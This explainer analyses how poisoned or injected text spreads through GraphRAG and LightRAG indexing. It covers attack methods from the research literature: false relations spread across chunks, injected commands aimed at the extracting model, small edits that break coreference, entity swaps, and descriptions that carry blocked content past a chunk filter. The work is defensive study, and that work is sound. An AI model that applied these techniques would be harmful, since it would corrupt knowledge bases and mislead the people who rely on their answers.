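# How injected text propagates through entity extraction and community summaries in GraphRAG

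## How GraphRAG turns documents into a graph and summaries

GraphRAG is a method for using a language model to answer questions about a collection of documents. The model first reads the whole collection and records the people, organizations, tools and other things mentioned in it, and how they are related. The system stores these records as a graph, which it uses to answer questions. The best-known version, published by a team at Microsoft Research in 2024, also divides the graph into clusters and has the model write a summary of each one.

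A model rewrites the documents several times before anyone sees an answer, and each rewrite can affect what happens to a false or hostile passage. The model may drop the passage early, or combine it with true statements about the same thing in a summary that presents it as established fact.

GraphRAG grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In plain RAG, the system cuts the documents into short chunks and computes an embedding for each chunk and for the user's question. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system picks the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and puts them in the model's prompt along with the question. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG, calls this vector RAG. It works well when a few passages hold the answer and badly when the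 question concerns the whole collection, such as what its main themes are. A fairly obvious way to poison vector RAG is to add a passage that resembles the expected question and asserts a wrong answer. If the search picks that passage, the model reads it word for word.

### The indexing pipeline, with a small example

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoning attacks on these systems, uses the computer worm Stuxnet as its running example. Three invented two-sentence documents about Stuxnet are enough to show how the pipeline works.

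- **Document A:** Stuxnet is a computer worm that came to light in 2010. Stuxnet uses DLL Injection to run its code inside other processes.
- **Document B:** DLL Injection forces a running process to load a foreign code library. Stuxnet uses DLL Injection to hide inside trusted processes.
- **Document C:** Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates DLL Injection by blocking suspicious process activity. API Monitoring detects DLL Injection by recording unusual system calls.

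No single document links Stuxnet to a defence, so someone who asks how to mitigate it needs a fact from A or B and another from C. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, and a graph should help answer them.

**Chunking.** The system first cuts the documents into chunks. Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 100 tokens of overlap. Defaults have changed since. An older version of Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow* gives 300 tokens, while newer documentation on the hosting site Mintlify gives 1,200. Longer chunks mean fewer model calls and lower cost, but the model misses more of the information early in the chunk. By default a chunk does not run across two documents, so A, B and C become one chunk each.

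**Extraction.** A language model reads each chunk separately and lists its entities, each with a name, type and short description, and the relations between them, each with a source, target and description. It would extract the entities Stuxnet and DLL Injection from document A, and one relation between them. The operator can have the model go over the chunk again for anything it missed, which the developers call gleaning. The model can also extract separate factual claims, but Microsoft leaves this option off by default because it generally needs prompt tuning to be useful. The graph therefore holds the model's account of the documents. Edge and colleagues describe extraction as a form of summarization, since the model may write down a relation that the text only implies.

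**Merging.** The same entity usually turns up in many chunks. Edge and colleagues joined these instances by exact string matching. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software merges entities that share both name and type. "Stuxnet" in A and B becomes one node, but "the Stuxnet worm" would become a second node. Edge and colleagues regard such duplicates as mostly harmless because they tend to end up in the same cluster. Relations merge when they have the same source and target. Each node and edge then has a list of descriptions, one from every chunk that mentioned it, and the number of duplicates of a relation becomes the weight of the edge. The relation between Stuxnet and DLL Injection appears in two chunks, so its weight is 2.

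The weight is a count of repetitions. This step does not check whether the two mentions are independent or whether either is true.

**Description writing.** A further call to the model condenses each list into a single description, with the instruction to keep all the distinct information. The chunks remain on record as source references. For the example, the result would look roughly like this, though a real model would choose its own words:

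| Entity | Chunks | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | A, B | A computer worm that came to light in 2010. It uses DLL Injection to run and hide its code inside other processes. |
| DLL Injection | A, B, C | A technique that forces a running process to load a foreign code library. |
| Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | C | A defence that blocks suspicious process activity. |
| API Monitoring | C | A defence that records unusual system calls. |

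| Relation | Chunks | Weight | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet → DLL Injection | A, B | 2 | Stuxnet uses DLL Injection to run its code inside trusted processes and hide there. |
| DLL Injection → Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | C | 1 | Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates DLL Injection. |
| DLL Injection → API Monitoring | C | 1 | API Monitoring detects DLL Injection. |

The description of the first relation already combines a sentence from document A with one from document B. A reader can see that it came from both documents but not which document each half came from.

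**Community detection.** Next, the system divides the graph into communities, clusters of entities with many links among themselves and few to the outside. It uses the Leiden algorithm, a standard method that searches for a division with high modularity. Modularity compares the edge weight that falls inside communities with what one would expect if the same nodes had formed their links at random:

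$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{w_c}{W} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2W} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of all edges, $w_c$ is the weight of the edges inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the weighted degrees of its nodes. A node's weighted degree is the total weight of the edges that touch it. In the example, $W$ is 4. Keeping all four entities together gives $Q = 0$. Splitting off API Monitoring leaves 0.75 of the weight inside communities, less than the expected 0.78, so $Q$ falls to about −0.03. Splitting off Behavior Prevention on Endpoint gives the same value, and every other split gives a lower one, so the four entities form one community.

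The algorithm groups entities using only edges and their weights, not the text. An attacker who can get the extracting model to produce new relations can therefore influence which entities are placed in the same community, regardless of the relations' content.

On a real corpus, the system divides each community into smaller ones, which produces a hierarchy. Mintlify's *Community detection* gives a default maximum of ten entities for the smallest communities. It also says that, by default, only the largest connected part of the graph is kept for clustering. Under that setting, the entities in a false statement would not be placed in any community if nothing else in the corpus mentioned them.

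**Community summaries.** Finally the model writes a report on each community from the descriptions of its entities and relations, with the reports on larger communities drawing on those of smaller ones where the full material would not fit. Only relations with both ends inside the community count as part of it in Microsoft's table schema. A report has a title, an overview and a list of findings. The overview for the example might read:

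> Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, uses DLL Injection to run and hide its code inside trusted processes. Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates this technique, and API Monitoring detects it.

A single paragraph now links Stuxnet to its countermeasures, a link that no document contained. GraphRAG is meant to make such connections, but one wrong relation in the middle of the chain would produce a wrong paragraph that reads just as fluently.

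Edge and colleagues indexed about a million tokens of podcast transcripts, which produced a graph of 8,564 entities and 20,691 relations. The hierarchy had 34 summaries at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest level they tested. The top-level summaries came to 26,657 tokens, about a fortieth of the length of the transcripts, so most individual statements cannot appear in them in any recognizable form.

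FastGraphRAG, a variant that Microsoft's *Indexing Methods* presents as a cheaper alternative, skips much of this process. Ordinary language-processing software picks out noun phrases as entities and links any two that occur in the same chunk. FastGraphRAG stores no descriptions, and the model writes the community reports directly from the original text. Results for the standard pipeline may therefore not apply to it. Microsoft's *GraphRAG* package page describes the GraphRAG code as a demonstration without official support.

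### Local and global search

Users can question the finished index in several ways, and the choice decides which of the stored texts the answering model reads.

Local search suits questions about particular things. According to Microsoft's *Local Search*, the system compares the question with the entity descriptions and picks the closest matches. From these it gathers neighbouring entities, relations, community reports and the original chunks that mention them. It then ranks this material and keeps what fits in one prompt. The default settings listed on Mintlify allow ten entities and ten relations in a context of 12,000 tokens, with half for original chunks and 15 percent for community reports. The reports come first in the prompt and the chunks last, according to Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, an engineering blog.

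For a question about how to mitigate Stuxnet, local search would start from the Stuxnet node, follow the relation to DLL Injection and the next one to Behavior Prevention on Endpoint, and give the model their descriptions along with the chunks and the report. A poisoned document's content can therefore reach the model in a description, in a report, or verbatim in the original chunk, as in plain RAG. The chunk can be included only if the search first picks an entity linked to it.

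Global search is for questions about the collection as a whole. In Edge and colleagues' design, the system takes all the community summaries at one level of the hierarchy, shuffles them and divides them into batches. For each batch, the model writes a partial answer and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards partial answers that score 0 and adds the rest to a new prompt, highest score first, until it reaches the token limit. The model writes the final answer from that prompt. It never reads the original chunks during global search, so a false claim can affect the answer only if it is in a community summary.

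Microsoft's *Query Engine* lists two further modes: DRIFT search, which uses community information to widen a local search, and basic search, which is plain RAG included for comparison. The published attacks do not cover the modes evenly. Liang and colleagues, for instance, concentrate on local search, where they see GraphRAG's main advantage over plain RAG, so their success rates are weak evidence about global search.

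### How LightRAG differs

LightRAG, which Guo, Xia and colleagues (2024) designed as a cheaper alternative to Microsoft's pipeline, is the other system that appears regularly in this research. The first half of its pipeline is much the same as Microsoft's. A model extracts entities and relations from chunks (1,200 tokens in their experiments), and the system merges duplicate entities and relations. For each entity and relation, the model also writes a paragraph summarizing the relevant snippets, and the system stores it under search keys. An entity's only key is its name, while a relation can have several keys, including broader themes that the model derives from the entities at its two ends.

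LightRAG's indexing stops there, without detecting communities or writing community summaries. The project's own page, HKUDS's *LightRAG*, describes the absence of community reports as a saving. An outside study, *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025), likewise describes a system that saves the graph directly without generating communities. The model still summarizes, but only one entity or relation at a time. An experiment on LightRAG can therefore show what happens to a false statement during extraction, merging and description writing, but not during community summarization. A result that holds for both GraphRAG and LightRAG probably does not depend on community summaries.

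LightRAG also has modes called "local" and "global", but its global search reads relation descriptions, while Microsoft's reads community reports. For each question, the model produces a set of specific keywords and a set of thematic ones. Local search matches the specific keywords against entities, and global search matches the thematic keywords against relations. Both then fetch the immediate neighbours in the graph. A hybrid mode combines the two. The current default, "mix", adds plain chunk search, so a poisoned passage can again be retrieved directly, as in ordinary RAG. It therefore matters which mode an attack paper used.

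Guo and colleagues tested how much LightRAG relies on its model-written descriptions by removing the original text from what it retrieves. A language model judged its answers against those of plain RAG on four sets of textbooks. Removing the original text changed LightRAG's win rate from 67.6 to 74.4 percent on agriculture and from 84.8 to 84.4 percent on law. The win rate dropped noticeably only on the mixed collection, from 60.0 to 55.6 percent. The judge assessed the breadth and usefulness of answers more than their accuracy, but the results suggest that the descriptions alone can supply most of what an answer needs, so an attacker who corrupts a description does not need the original passage to be retrieved as well.

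The systems also take in new documents differently. LightRAG runs the same extraction on a new document and adds the nodes and edges to the existing graph. Guo and colleagues assumed that Microsoft's system would have to rebuild all its communities. They estimated that doubling their legal collection, which had 1,399 communities, would use about 14 million tokens to rewrite the reports. That estimate dates from 2024, and Microsoft's table schema now has fields for merging updates incrementally. In either system, a poisoned document added late can still affect descriptions that the model wrote much earlier.

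### The attacker and the measure of success

Most of the research assumes an attacker who can write text but cannot access the system's internals. In Liang and colleagues' version, the attacker can only add text to the corpus before indexing, and has no access to the clean documents, the graph, the search component or the answering model. The attacker knows which questions to target and uses their own language model to help guess which entities and relations those questions depend on. This is a realistic position for anyone who can post to a wiki, forum or shared drive that someone later indexes. In other work, the attacker can change a few words in existing documents. These edits add almost no text, and readers may already trust the documents that contain them.

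The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions for which the attack succeeds. Papers count success in two ways. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. For a set $X$ of questions $x$ with correct answers $y$, and $\hat{y}$ for the answer the system gives, Liang and colleagues define

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \neq y]$$

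where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. In a targeted attack the attacker has chosen a particular wrong answer $y^*$ in advance, and the condition becomes $\hat{y} = y^*$.

The untargeted formula contains no comparison with an unpoisoned system. A question that the system would have got wrong anyway counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose a system errs on 60 of 300 questions when the documents are clean, and poisoning spoils another 90. The untargeted success rate is 150 out of 300, or 50 percent, but the attack changed the outcome of only 30 percent of the questions. In general, if $e$ is the error rate on clean documents and $f$ the share of previously correct answers that the attack spoils, the reported rate is

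$$\text{ASR} = e + (1 - e)f$$

as long as the poison does not accidentally repair any wrong answers.

This matters most when a paper compares two systems. If plain RAG errs on 30 percent of the clean questions and GraphRAG on 10 percent, and an attack spoils half of the correct answers in each, the reported error rates would be 65 and 55 percent. GraphRAG would look ten points more resistant only because it was more accurate before the attack. Interpreting the gap requires both systems' clean error rates on the same questions. A targeted rate largely avoids the problem, since a system seldom gives the attacker's chosen answer by chance, but it leaves out attacks that cause a different wrong answer.

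## What entity extraction keeps, drops and distorts

Extraction is the first step that rewrites a hostile passage. Anything the model records as an entity or relation enters the graph in the model's own words. Later indexing steps don't use the rest of the passage, which stays in the original chunk.

### Which sentences become relations

Passages written to poison plain RAG tend to have two parts, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *KEPo* (2026), a paper on attacks against GraphRAG. The head, usually based on the expected question, raises the passage's search ranking, and the tail asserts the wrong answer. The head works only while its wording stays intact, but Liang and colleagues found that the extracting model paraphrases or cuts such prefixes. Chen and colleagues add that the head usually lacks a complete triple (two entities with a relation between them), so it adds little to the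 graph.

Suppose an attacker wants the system to answer that disk defragmentation mitigates Stuxnet. The head might repeat the question "What mitigates Stuxnet?" Because the question makes no claim about Stuxnet, the extractor would record at most one more mention of an entity already in the graph. If the tail states only that the correct answer is disk defragmentation, the relation to Stuxnet is implicit. The model might infer it from the question, record Disk Defragmentation as an entity without relations, or leave it out. A plain statement that disk defragmentation mitigates Stuxnet is much easier to extract because it contains two named entities and a relation, like the true sentences in document C. The extraction step does not check it against anything.

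Extractors do infer relations that a text leaves implicit. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls Borhane Alaouié a Lebanese film director. From this, a model can produce a statement about his nationality, although the sentence never uses the word "nationality". A passage without an explicit triple may therefore still add a relation to the graph, so Chen and colleagues' argument about heads and tails describes a tendency with exceptions.

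Even a clearly worded false sentence can be lost during extraction. Liang and colleagues report that the extracting model may omit the false text altogether. One possible reason is that the model learned the correct fact in training and leaves out text that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that ordinary poisoning is weak because false statements conflict with facts already in the graph and therefore integrate badly. That conflict may matter later, but it cannot explain an omission during extraction in Microsoft's pipeline, because the extractor processes each chunk separately, without access to the rest of the graph.

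The omission may also be unrelated to falsehood, since extractors make many mistakes on accurate text. *LINK-KG* (2025), which describes a system for building graphs from legal documents about human smuggling, reports that GraphRAG often misses entities or assigns them the wrong type in dense text because it extracts all entity types and relations in one pass. Where merging requires matching types, a mention with the wrong type becomes a separate node, and its relations attach to that node instead of the main one.

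El Amrani and Galárraga found errors even under unusually favourable conditions. Their system stores extracted statements in a database and answers by running a query, so a user can trace each answer to the words it came from. They tested it on 400 questions that require several facts, giving the model only the relevant passages, along with the question, the expected answer and the reasoning behind it. The system still returned no answer to 66 of the 200 questions from MuSiQue, the harder of the two question sets. Some of these failures came from the database queries, and the paper does not give a count for each cause, but individual cases show how extraction can go wrong. In one, the graph recorded a man's father and the father's date of birth under different identifiers for the father, so the query could not connect them. In another, the source called a film Indian and the extractor attached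 that nationality to its director, an error that could not be found by checking the source for false statements. The final answer was still right.

Liang and colleagues observed that when several poisoned sentences share a chunk, the model may extract only some of them. Their attack, GRAGPoison, which plants false relations that many questions depend on, therefore spreads its text over several chunks. When they removed this step, the attack's success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points on average, so most of its effect does not depend on spreading. The extractor could still have missed more than 4.2 percent of the false relations, because an attack can succeed without all of them.

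Someone who can add documents can easily spread injected text across chunks, because several short posts will by default end up in separate chunks, whatever the chunk size. Gleaning, the optional second extraction pass, could reduce the need for spreading, because it can recover false relations that the first pass missed as well as true ones.

### Instructions aimed at the extracting model

An attacker can also use prompt injection, writing commands that tell the model to disregard its task and do something else. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not work against GraphRAG because such commands lack meaningful entities and relations, so they never enter the graph and cannot mislead the system's answers.

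A command that names no entities gives the extractor little to record, but the extractor might still obey it. The extractor is a language model, and it reads the command in the same prompt as the operator's instructions.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an injected instruction to output nothing. If the answering model obeyed, the user would see a blank reply, but if the extracting model obeyed, the chunk would yield no entities or relations, and any true statements in it would be missing from the graph. The command itself would not appear in the graph whether the extractor obeyed or ignored it, so its absence does not show that it was harmless. The damage would depend on what else was in the chunk. An attacker who can only add new documents would mostly erase their own text, but one who can edit a trusted page might remove facts that the graph needs.

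The argument doesn't apply to commands that name entities. Such a command might become part of an entity's description, which the model reads again when it condenses descriptions and writes community summaries. It is unclear whether it would still work as a command after the extractor reworded it.

Models that extract entities follow instructions about what to leave out. The prompt in *LINK-KG* includes a step where the model removes government-related entities according to predefined rules. That instruction comes from the operator, and a model may give less weight to a command inside the document. The difference would depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, and no published test seems to have measured it for GraphRAG extraction.

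Chen and colleagues tested prompt injection only by its effect on final answers. They compared three conventional kinds of attack on GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark with questions about older fiction and cancer guidelines, and all three performed poorly against GraphRAG. But an injected command can fail because the extractor drops it, the search does not retrieve its chunk, or the answering model refuses to follow it. Final answers do not show which of these happened, and they may not reveal that facts are missing from the graph unless a question needs those facts. A direct test would run extraction on the same documents with and without the command and compare the resulting entities and relations, repeating each run to allow for ordinary variation.

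The experiments used nano-GraphRAG, a simplified open-source implementation, because Microsoft's full system was too expensive to run. The results may not apply to the full system.

The argument also doesn't cover Microsoft's local search, which can give the answering model original chunks as well, so a command can reach the model without entering the graph. A few ordinary sentences about Stuxnet in the same chunk would be enough to link the command to the Stuxnet node. In global search, the command would have to affect the index first.

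### Edits that stop mentions from merging

Extraction can also go wrong without any added document or false statement. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who changes a few words in existing sources, such as Wikipedia pages. The paper presents a targeted attack, which rewrites passages to control particular answers, and a "universal" attack, which is meant to damage the graph as a whole.

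The universal attack exploits the different ways a text can refer to the same thing. Stuxnet might appear on a page first by name, then as "the worm" and then as "it". To attach all the facts to Stuxnet, the extractor must link these expressions to one entity, a task known as coreference resolution. The attacker uses a language model to find such chains of references in each chunk and propose small rewrites that weaken them, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a vague noun phrase or altering the form of a name. Each rewrite has to stay fluent, keep the local meaning and change very little text.

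The attacker cannot see the real graph, so the attack estimates the effect of each rewrite by extracting entities and relations from the chunk before and after the change. It then picks the rewrite with the highest score:

$$I = \alpha S_{\text{entity}} + \beta S_{\text{relation}} + \gamma (1 - S_{\text{vec}})$$

$S_{\text{entity}}$ measures how many entities appear in only one of the two versions, and $S_{\text{relation}}$ does the same for relations. $S_{\text{vec}}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten chunks. Wen and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.25 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. They write that the last term favours rewrites close to the original in meaning, but $1 - S_{\text{vec}}$ grows as the similarity falls, so the printed formula favours rewrites further from it. Either the formula contains a mistake or the limit on edit size kept the changes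 subtle.

The attack was tested on the Wikipedia page about the Russo-Ukrainian War and on *The Little Prince*. It changed 60 of the Wikipedia page's reported 134,072 words. The accuracy of Microsoft GraphRAG's answers fell from 95 to 50 percent, and LightRAG's fell from 90 to 45 percent. LightRAG has no community summaries, so the damage does not seem to depend on them.

Wen and colleagues report that *The Little Prince* has 94,496 words, but English editions have roughly 17,000, so the reported text lengths look doubtful. The totals may be character counts. If so, the attack changed a share of the text several times larger than reported, though still well under one percent.

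They measured the damage to the graph by comparing the versions built before and after the edits. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap.

| System and text | Entities, before → after | Relations, before → after | Entities retained | Relations retained | Jaccard similarity of relations |
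|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, Russo-Ukrainian War | 347 → 327 | 379 → 390 | 56% | 28% | 0.158 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104 → 97 | 119 → 121 | 58% | 35% | 0.212 |
| LightRAG, Russo-Ukrainian War | 436 → 405 | 388 → 378 | 43% | 14% | 0.079 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163 → 131 | 175 → 167 | 39% | 23% | 0.136 |

These figures are hard to attribute to the attack alone. In the first row, the two graphs share about 105 relations. About 274 of the original relations disappeared and 285 new ones appeared, which is more than nine changes per edited word, even though the average entity in the original graph had only about two relations.

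A language model that reads the same text twice may choose a different form of a name or include a minor relation that it left out the first time. If the comparison matches entities by name, a small difference in naming counts as one entity lost and another gained, and every relation of that entity changes too. If the losses were independent, retaining 56 percent of entities would by itself leave about 32 percent of relations with both ends intact, close to the 28 percent that Wen and colleagues measured. They report no comparison between two graphs built from the same clean text, so it is unknown how much of the change would have happened without any edits.

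The counts also fit poorly with Wen and colleagues' explanation. They expect broken references to split one entity into many disconnected nodes, which should increase the number of entities, but the number fell in all four cases. Perhaps the extractor dropped mentions that had become vague. Changing a name can prevent a merge with mentions elsewhere, but changing a pronoun can only affect extraction from its own chunk, because pronouns play no part in merging across chunks.

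The drop in accuracy is better evidence of real harm. Wen and colleagues also tried an attack that replaces words with synonyms and ignores references, after which accuracy was 85 percent on both systems. Those graphs were also built from edited text, so rebuilding the graph probably does not explain a fall to 50 percent. The result also fits Chen and colleagues' view that simple word substitution has little effect on GraphRAG because language models understand the replacements.

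The test was small, however, with 20 to 30 questions per document. GPT-4o wrote the questions, people reviewed them, and a language model judged the answers. On 20 questions, a fall from 95 to 50 percent is a fall from 19 correct answers to 10. That drop is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, but the true accuracy after the attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. Smaller differences mean very little. For example, setting the three weights in the formula equal gave an accuracy of 55 percent instead of 50, which would be a difference of one answer on 20 questions.

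It is also unclear how well the attack would work on a larger collection. Each test used a single long text, whereas a company's files may state an important fact in several places. In the Stuxnet example, blurring the name in document A would reduce the weight of the relation to DLL Injection from 2 to 1, but document B would keep the relation in the graph. The attacker also needs to read the text to edit it, which is a serious obstacle for private files but a minor one for a public wiki. Chen and colleagues excluded Wen and colleagues' attacks from their comparison on the grounds that they require white-box access to the database.

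### Swapping one name for another

The universal attack makes references vague. *LogicPoison*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), describes an attack that instead makes them precise but wrong by swapping entities for others of the same type, such as one person for another. This attack targets hubs, which are entities with many relations, and bridges, which connect the facts needed for a multi-hop answer.

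DLL Injection is both a hub and a bridge in the Stuxnet example. Suppose someone replaces it in document C with Process Hollowing, another technique for running code inside a process. The sentences remain grammatical and give the extractor clear entities and relations. In the resulting graph, Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates Process Hollowing, and API Monitoring detects it. Stuxnet is still linked to DLL Injection, but no path leads from DLL Injection to a countermeasure.

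A swap of this kind adds a false relation and removes the true one that would have contradicted it. An attacker who only adds documents cannot remove the true relation, because the original sentence remains in the corpus and the extractor will usually find it. The swap also splits the example graph into a part with three entities and a part with two. By default, GraphRAG clusters only the largest connected part, so Stuxnet would not belong to any community. In a real corpus, other documents would probably keep it connected, so an attacker would need to change most of the places that state the link.

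## How merging mixes true and false statements and loses their source

A large corpus may mention Stuxnet in hundreds of chunks, and the extractor writes a new record for each one. The indexing software then merges records that appear to concern the same thing, so a false statement that gets through extraction can end up in the same description as true ones.

### When two mentions count as one

Microsoft's released code converts names to capitals before comparing them, so "Stuxnet" and "STUXNET" match. According to *Combine text extraction, network analysis, and LLM prompting and summarization*, an article by the graph database company Neo4j, a relation in Microsoft's system has a description but no type. The system therefore puts every statement about the same pair of entities on one edge, whatever the statement asserts. If one chunk affirms that Stuxnet uses DLL Injection and another denies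 it, the software merges the two statements.

LightRAG matches entities by name alone, so a mention with the wrong type still joins the main node, which keeps whichever type occurs most often. Microsoft's system also requires the types to match. Neither system checks at this point that two mentions of a name refer to the same thing. Two engineers called John Smith become one person with both careers, so merging can produce a false description from documents that are all true.

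The released code also sets edge weights differently. Edge and colleagues counted duplicate relations, while the code adds up the numeric strength scores that the extracting model gives each relation. Two mentions of the link between Stuxnet and DLL Injection, scored 8 and 7, would give a weight of 15 instead of 2. In both versions, a denial adds to the weight just as an affirmation does, so a document that denies the link would make the two entities more likely to share a community.

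Repetition matters a lot under these rules, although exact copies may not help an attacker. Code in Neo4j's *Under the Covers With LightRAG* shows that LightRAG keeps only one copy of documents with identical text. It would still treat reworded copies as separate documents.

### What the model does with contradictory descriptions

According to the GraphRAG documentation on Mintlify, when the model condenses a list of descriptions into one summary, the summary replaces the list. Microsoft's code stores a single description unchanged. LightRAG joins descriptions end to end and calls the model only when the list passes a set length, so in a small corpus two contradictory sentences may stand next to each other.

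Microsoft's default prompt tells the model to keep all the information in the descriptions but also to "resolve the contradictions" between them. Doing both is hard because resolving a contradiction usually means leaving something out.

The model receives the name of the entity or relation and the list of descriptions, without the titles, authors or dates of the source documents. It can judge the descriptions by how many agree, how plausible each one sounds, or what it learned in training. It cannot tell whether a description came from an official manual or an anonymous forum post unless the extractor mentioned the source in the description.

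Early versions of LightRAG used nearly the same prompt. A later version asks the model to first consider whether the conflict comes from different things that share a name and, if so, to describe them separately. Otherwise the model should try to reconcile the statements, or present both and note the uncertainty. This is better because a reader of the description can at least see the dispute, but they still can't see which document supports which side.

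Some evidence suggests that models settle contradictions in favour of the truth. Liang and colleagues report that a model tends to write accurate descriptions when original and poisoned text appear in the same context, even at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. They attribute this to a preference for reliable and coherent knowledge but do not report how often it happens. Their questions also include well-known subjects such as Stuxnet, where the model may have learned the correct answer in training. Training would not help it with a company's internal deadlines or a regulation that changed last month.

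LightRAG may repeat the rewriting as new documents arrive. ndcorder (2026), in *feat*, a proposed change to its code, complained that the software called the model again even for entities whose descriptions had not changed. When LightRAG adds new material to an entity that already has a summary, it includes that summary in the new list as a single item. If ten chunks supported the true statement when the model wrote the summary, and three false descriptions arrive later, the list contains one item with the true statement instead of ten, alongside the three false ones. The model may still favor the summary, which will often be longer and more detailed, but the list no longer shows how many chunks agreed.

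Not every graph system rewrites descriptions this way. Cognee, which makes software for AI memory, has deprecated a step in which a model rewrote each entity's description using its neighbours in the graph. Its documentation now recommends a review that checks an entity's facts against the documents and dates they came from and leaves the extracted descriptions unchanged. The documentation does not show how accurate the review is, but the reviewing model has information about sources that Microsoft's summarizing model lacks.

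### A competing relation in the Stuxnet graph

Suppose an attacker adds a document D to the three about Stuxnet, with a false statement that Liang and colleagues use as their example: Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing. To make it look like the others, D adds that Stuxnet does so to run its code inside other processes. The extractor would record a new entity, a new relation and one more description of Stuxnet. Merging would then produce these lists:

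| Record | Chunks | Descriptions in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | A, B, D | Two true, one false |
| Stuxnet → DLL Injection | A, B | Two true |
| Stuxnet → Process Hollowing | D | One false |
| Process Hollowing | D | One, taken from the false document |

The two relations start at the same entity but end at different ones, so they form separate edges. The software does not put their descriptions in the same list, and no step compares them. The false relation has only one description, which Microsoft's code stores exactly as the extractor wrote it.

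The true and false statements meet only in the description of Stuxnet itself. A model might condense that list as follows:

> A computer worm that came to light in 2010. It uses DLL Injection and Process Hollowing to run and hide its code inside trusted processes.

The sources for this description are A, B and D, but nothing in it shows that the words "and Process Hollowing" come from D alone. The false claim has also gained details from the true ones. Document D states only that the worm uses Process Hollowing to run its code. The merged sentence adds that the technique also hides code and that this happens inside trusted processes. Both details come from document B's sentence about DLL Injection.

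The model could write this without overlooking a contradiction, because a worm can use two techniques. An instruction to resolve contradictions does nothing about a false statement that is compatible with the true one. Two different values contradict each other only for some facts, such as a person's date of birth or the minimum staircase width that a rule sets for a given case.

If document D had instead stated that Stuxnet does not use DLL Injection, its relation would connect the same two entities as the true one, so their descriptions would share an edge. The model would then have to resolve a contradiction, with two descriptions supporting the true statement and one contradicting it. The competing relation would probably work better for the attacker, because nothing on its edge contradicts it.

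### How merged descriptions get past a document filter

If a description mixes several sources, a defence that removes untrusted documents from the prompt may not remove their content. Yingyan He (2026) encountered this problem in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, while testing defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. The work is a master's thesis on one system, LightRAG 1.5.8, with one language model writing the answers.

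The main index contained two official UK publications on building regulations: a manual to the regulations and a merged volume of the Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting them. LightRAG divided them into 850 chunks and extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The system answered 150 test questions three times each, on details such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required correct values and was not a refusal. The settings let entity and relation descriptions from the graph fill almost half of the model's context, up to 14,000 of 30,000 tokens.

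One of the defences checked retrieved chunks against a list of approved files. The list included a hash of each file, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Chunks from unlisted files received such a low score that they dropped out of the prompt. The obvious drawback is that this would also block a legitimate new document that nobody had added to the list yet. To measure that cost, He took a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and wrote 20 further questions that depend on it. The filter was on in all three versions of the test:

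| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| In the index, but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the index and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

The second result was as good as the third, but it should have been close to the first if the filter had kept the amendment's content out of the prompt. The scores reflect a review by the thesis author, who judged the doubtful answers without knowing which version had produced them. The pattern does not depend on this review, since the automatic scores before it were 2, 15 and 13.

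The thesis also examined the prompts given to the model. For 16 of the 20 questions, the amendment had distinctive, searchable wording, and the experiment captured the full prompt three times for each. With the amendment off the approved list, its wording appeared in the entity or relation descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions, but never in the chunks. When the amendment was not in the index, the search found no matches in 48 prompts, so the earlier matches did not come from similar phrases in the other documents.

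The filter worked as designed on the chunks, but it did not check the descriptions, where LightRAG had already written the amendment's content during indexing.

False content spread the same way. He attacked 72 questions with false relations and collected 216 answers. The attack succeeded in 34 of the answers without the filter and 5 with it, and none of those 5 cited an injected chunk. Two later rounds left 9 and 11 successes, none of which cited an injected chunk either. On the clean index, none of 450 answers met the same definition of success, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

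This evidence is thinner than the evidence from the amendment test. The thesis captured only six full prompts, three for each of two of the questions where an attack had survived. The false claim was in the relation descriptions in all six and in the entity descriptions in four, but never in the chunks. Both questions were chosen because the attack had worked, so they can't show how often false content survives merging. The drop from 34 successes to 5 suggests that most attacks needed their chunks in the prompt. Part of the contrast with the amendment may be because the attack test was stricter, since an attack also had to displace the correct value.

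Even so, 17 correct answers out of 20 show that merged descriptions can carry enough of a blocked document to answer questions about it. Filtering chunks is therefore a weak safeguard in LightRAG. It should be equally weak in any system that writes descriptions before the filter runs and then gives them to the answering model, though He tested only LightRAG.

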